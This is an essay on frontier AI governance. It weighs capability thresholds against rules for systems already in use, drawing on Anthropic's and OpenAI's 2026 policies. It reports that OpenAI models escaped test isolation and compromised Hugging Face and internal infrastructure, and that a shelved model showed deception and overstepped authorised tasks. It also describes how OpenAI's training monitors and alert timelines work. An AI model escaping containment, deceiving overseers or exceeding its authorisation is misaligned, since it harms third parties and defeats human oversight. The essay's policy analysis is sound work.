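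The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the earlier policy required a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. The next levels would probably have required protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, and a RAND report described the strongest standard of protection as "currently not possible". Karnofsky, who led the revision, thought the old rule implied a pause that might last years, and that it would not have been a good idea for one company to pause alone.

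He asked people to judge such changes on their merits instead of treating every change as a betrayal. That is fair, and Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders can at least see what has changed. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing has become hard, and Anthropic withdrew this promise before it was tested.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes holding developers to the thresholds that people might have set in 2020, such as a model breaking out of containment in a toy example or showing some ability to act as an agent. Models have since done both. Some of those thresholds would have been badly chosen, because nobody in 2020 knew which early signs would turn out to be harmless. Still, the exercise helps people notice how ordinary an alarming ability can seem once everybody has it, which is roughly what happened with naval guns.

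### Tests that models outgrow

By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. More than nine months after Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards, Karnofsky, who had once imagined a single "risk line", wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

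The same happened with AI research. In a February 2026 notice, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling out that possibility was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it liked. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which is almost exactly the current policy's threshold for acceleration. The estimate does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed that threshold, because METR's plausible range extends to both sides of it and the policy's test also depends on whether progress will keep accelerating.

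In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold. That threshold is for models that could let a well-funded team design and use a new kind of chemical or biological weapon without recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. His doubt is reasonable, because a model that can do nine of the ten difficult steps in making a weapon still cannot make it, and its successor may learn the tenth while scoring only slightly higher on a list of questions.

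The weapons talks had nearly the opposite problem. AI models reached the level needed to pass the tests before anyone knew what passing meant, whereas diplomats discussed a level of autonomy that no weapon was close to.

### Harm below the line

In July 2026, news broke that OpenAI's models had escaped a test and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned down. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

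OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6, then its newest model, at the High level in cybersecurity, one below Critical, and Astra was not involved. Some outside experts thought the models must already have reached Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. One clause of the Critical definition does sound similar. It covers a model that plans and carries out a new kind of attack on well-defended systems when given only a general goal. But another clause requires working attacks of every severity on many critical systems, far more than breaking into one company.

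Who is right hardly matters for preventing harm. If the models were above the threshold, the company failed to notice that they had crossed it, and if they were below it, the threshold was too high to prevent the break-in. OpenAI's framework is aimed at harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it was never likely to stop an incident of this size, even though an agent that escapes from a test is a warning about worse incidents.

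### The line as permission

An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds. This rule is meant to spare harmless systems from extra safeguards, but it becomes a problem if people treat "below the threshold" as "safe" or look for reasons to classify a model as below it.

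There is no clear public case from 2025 or 2026 of a company releasing a dangerous model because it had wrongly judged the model to be below a threshold. The nearest evidence is Karnofsky's account of working on the policy. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, because crossing the next threshold would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable judgments. But the people interpreting the ambiguous tests were the same people a positive result would hurt, and most outsiders could not check their reasoning.

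Outside testers would help, but they have not covered every threshold. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside groups evaluated GPT-5.5's biology and hacking skills for its safety documentation, but no one outside OpenAI evaluated its capacity for self-improvement.

### Duties for systems already in use

Anthropic and OpenAI both added rules based on present capabilities during 2026. OpenAI's rules are more detailed about what agents may do unattended. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI now monitors training and testing with tools for all models at least as capable as Sol, a model it already had. Detectors monitor the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look for data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat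 safeguards. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a model seems to have breached a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

That is far longer than a Phalanx crew gets, but an agent can do a lot in an hour. OpenAI therefore also requires stronger isolation for programs that models write, so that a break-in at one point does not give an agent internet access.

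Companies and governments have introduced several other duties of this kind:

- **Scheduled reviews.** Anthropic has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, including some that only its staff use. About once a year it hires an outsider to check that it followed its own procedures.
- **Safety documents.** OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
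- **Incident reporting.** OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes incident disclosure among the company's safety practices. European law requires reports of serious incidents too, though the duty applies only to models in the systemic-risk class, so it is still partly a threshold rule.
- **Resident evaluators.** OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and when the evaluators may publish.
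- **Audits.** On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know all the standards.

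OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows why it matters to test a model's behaviour as well as its capability. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI held the model back because of this behaviour, although it had already released the first Astra model, which was at the company's highest level of hacking capability. A threshold based only on capability would have given no reason to treat the later model more strictly.

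### What present-capability rules cost

These duties also burden harmless work. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. Its security changes also delayed a good deal of research. Ordinary users face restrictions too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced security features, and that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse. Such mistakes are possible because an attempt to repair a flaw may look much like an attempt to exploit it.

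False alarms also wear out the people who check them. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and its detectors wrongly flag one in 10,000. Staff must then check 100 false alarms every day, and after a few months they may dismiss a real one as quickly as the rest. Patriot crews instead trusted alarms too much, but the underlying difficulty is similar. Karnofsky also worries that staff who find a safeguard unreasonable will follow its letter and ignore its purpose.

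### If autonomy creeps

Suppose a company's agents can do five-hour tasks today, and that this time horizon doubles every four months. A rule requires stronger safeguards once the horizon reaches 40 hours. Testing takes three months, and building the safeguards takes another six.

| Month | Time horizon | What happens under the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 hours | Nothing |
| 12 | 40 hours | Agents reach the line and testing begins |
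| 15 | 67 hours | Tests confirm the crossing and work on safeguards begins |
| 21 | 190 hours | Safeguards are ready |

If development continues throughout, the safeguards for 40-hour agents arrive when agents can do tasks nearly five times as long. The company could pause for nine months instead, but that is the kind of promise Anthropic withdrew. Or it could start preparing earlier, at:

**starting point = line ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)**

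If preparation takes nine months and the agents' time horizon doubles every four, the company would need to start preparing for the 40-hour threshold when the horizon reaches 40 ÷ 2^(9 ÷ 4), or about 8.4 hours. The agents will reach that point in three months. If the horizon doubled every two months, the starting point would be 1.8 hours, and the company would already be late. Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin of this kind, set at a sixfold increase in a model's effective training compute. Anthropic removed the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise one.

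Rules based on present capabilities do better here because monitoring and incident reports start in month 0, so the company can learn from small accidents with five-hour agents before it gives anyone a 40-hour one. Karnofsky concedes much of this point. He thinks if-then commitments suit risks that people can prevent in advance, but not harms that build up through many small incidents.

Reviewers can still miss gradual change even when they review agents on a regular schedule. If they compare agents only with those in the last report, every step may look acceptable, much as armed forces came to accept a few seconds of supervision as normal. Reviewers could guard against this by also comparing agents with those from a fixed date. For example, they could compare the share of agents' actions that a person checks now with the share a person checked in 2026.

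### If autonomy jumps

If the next model goes from five hours to 80 in a single step, starting preparations at 8.4 hours doesn't help, because the company never has a model in between. But if the company tests the new model before anyone uses it, the result will be far over the threshold, and the rule will block release until safeguards are ready. A threshold rule can work well against an unpredicted jump. Mowshowitz's doubt is about advance warning, and the Astra case suggests that a late warning can still come before release.

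A late warning is less useful inside the company, because by the time the company tests the new model, the model may already have been using tools during training. The Hugging Face break-in also began during a test, before public release was being considered.

Incident reports would help little in this case, because all the earlier incidents involved five-hour agents. The next scheduled review might be months away, and detectors trained on old kinds of misbehaviour might miss new ones. Isolation is the one present-capability rule that could still work, because a sandbox can contain a model whose abilities nobody predicted, unless the model is skilled enough to break out.

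### Using both

The choice between capability thresholds and rules on present systems should depend mostly on whether the first accident would be too harmful to accept as a lesson. An engineered pandemic would be, so a threshold for biological weapons is worth having even if the tests are ambiguous. With agents that gradually take on longer tasks and more permissions, people have mostly been able to learn from accidents so far, so regulators should rely mainly on rules for present systems. OpenAI already combines the two approaches. It monitors training and tests that involve tool use for every model from Sol upwards, and after the alarm about Astra it extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools.

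Developers could connect the two types more closely by counting an incident as crossing a threshold. If a model broke out of a test and entered another company's systems, its developer would have to apply the next level's safeguards until it could show that they were unnecessary. After the Hugging Face incident, this rule would have made the argument over the word "Critical" much less important. The rule would also give companies a strong reason to keep quiet about incidents, so it would need resident evaluators or auditors who could see incidents for themselves and were free to report them.
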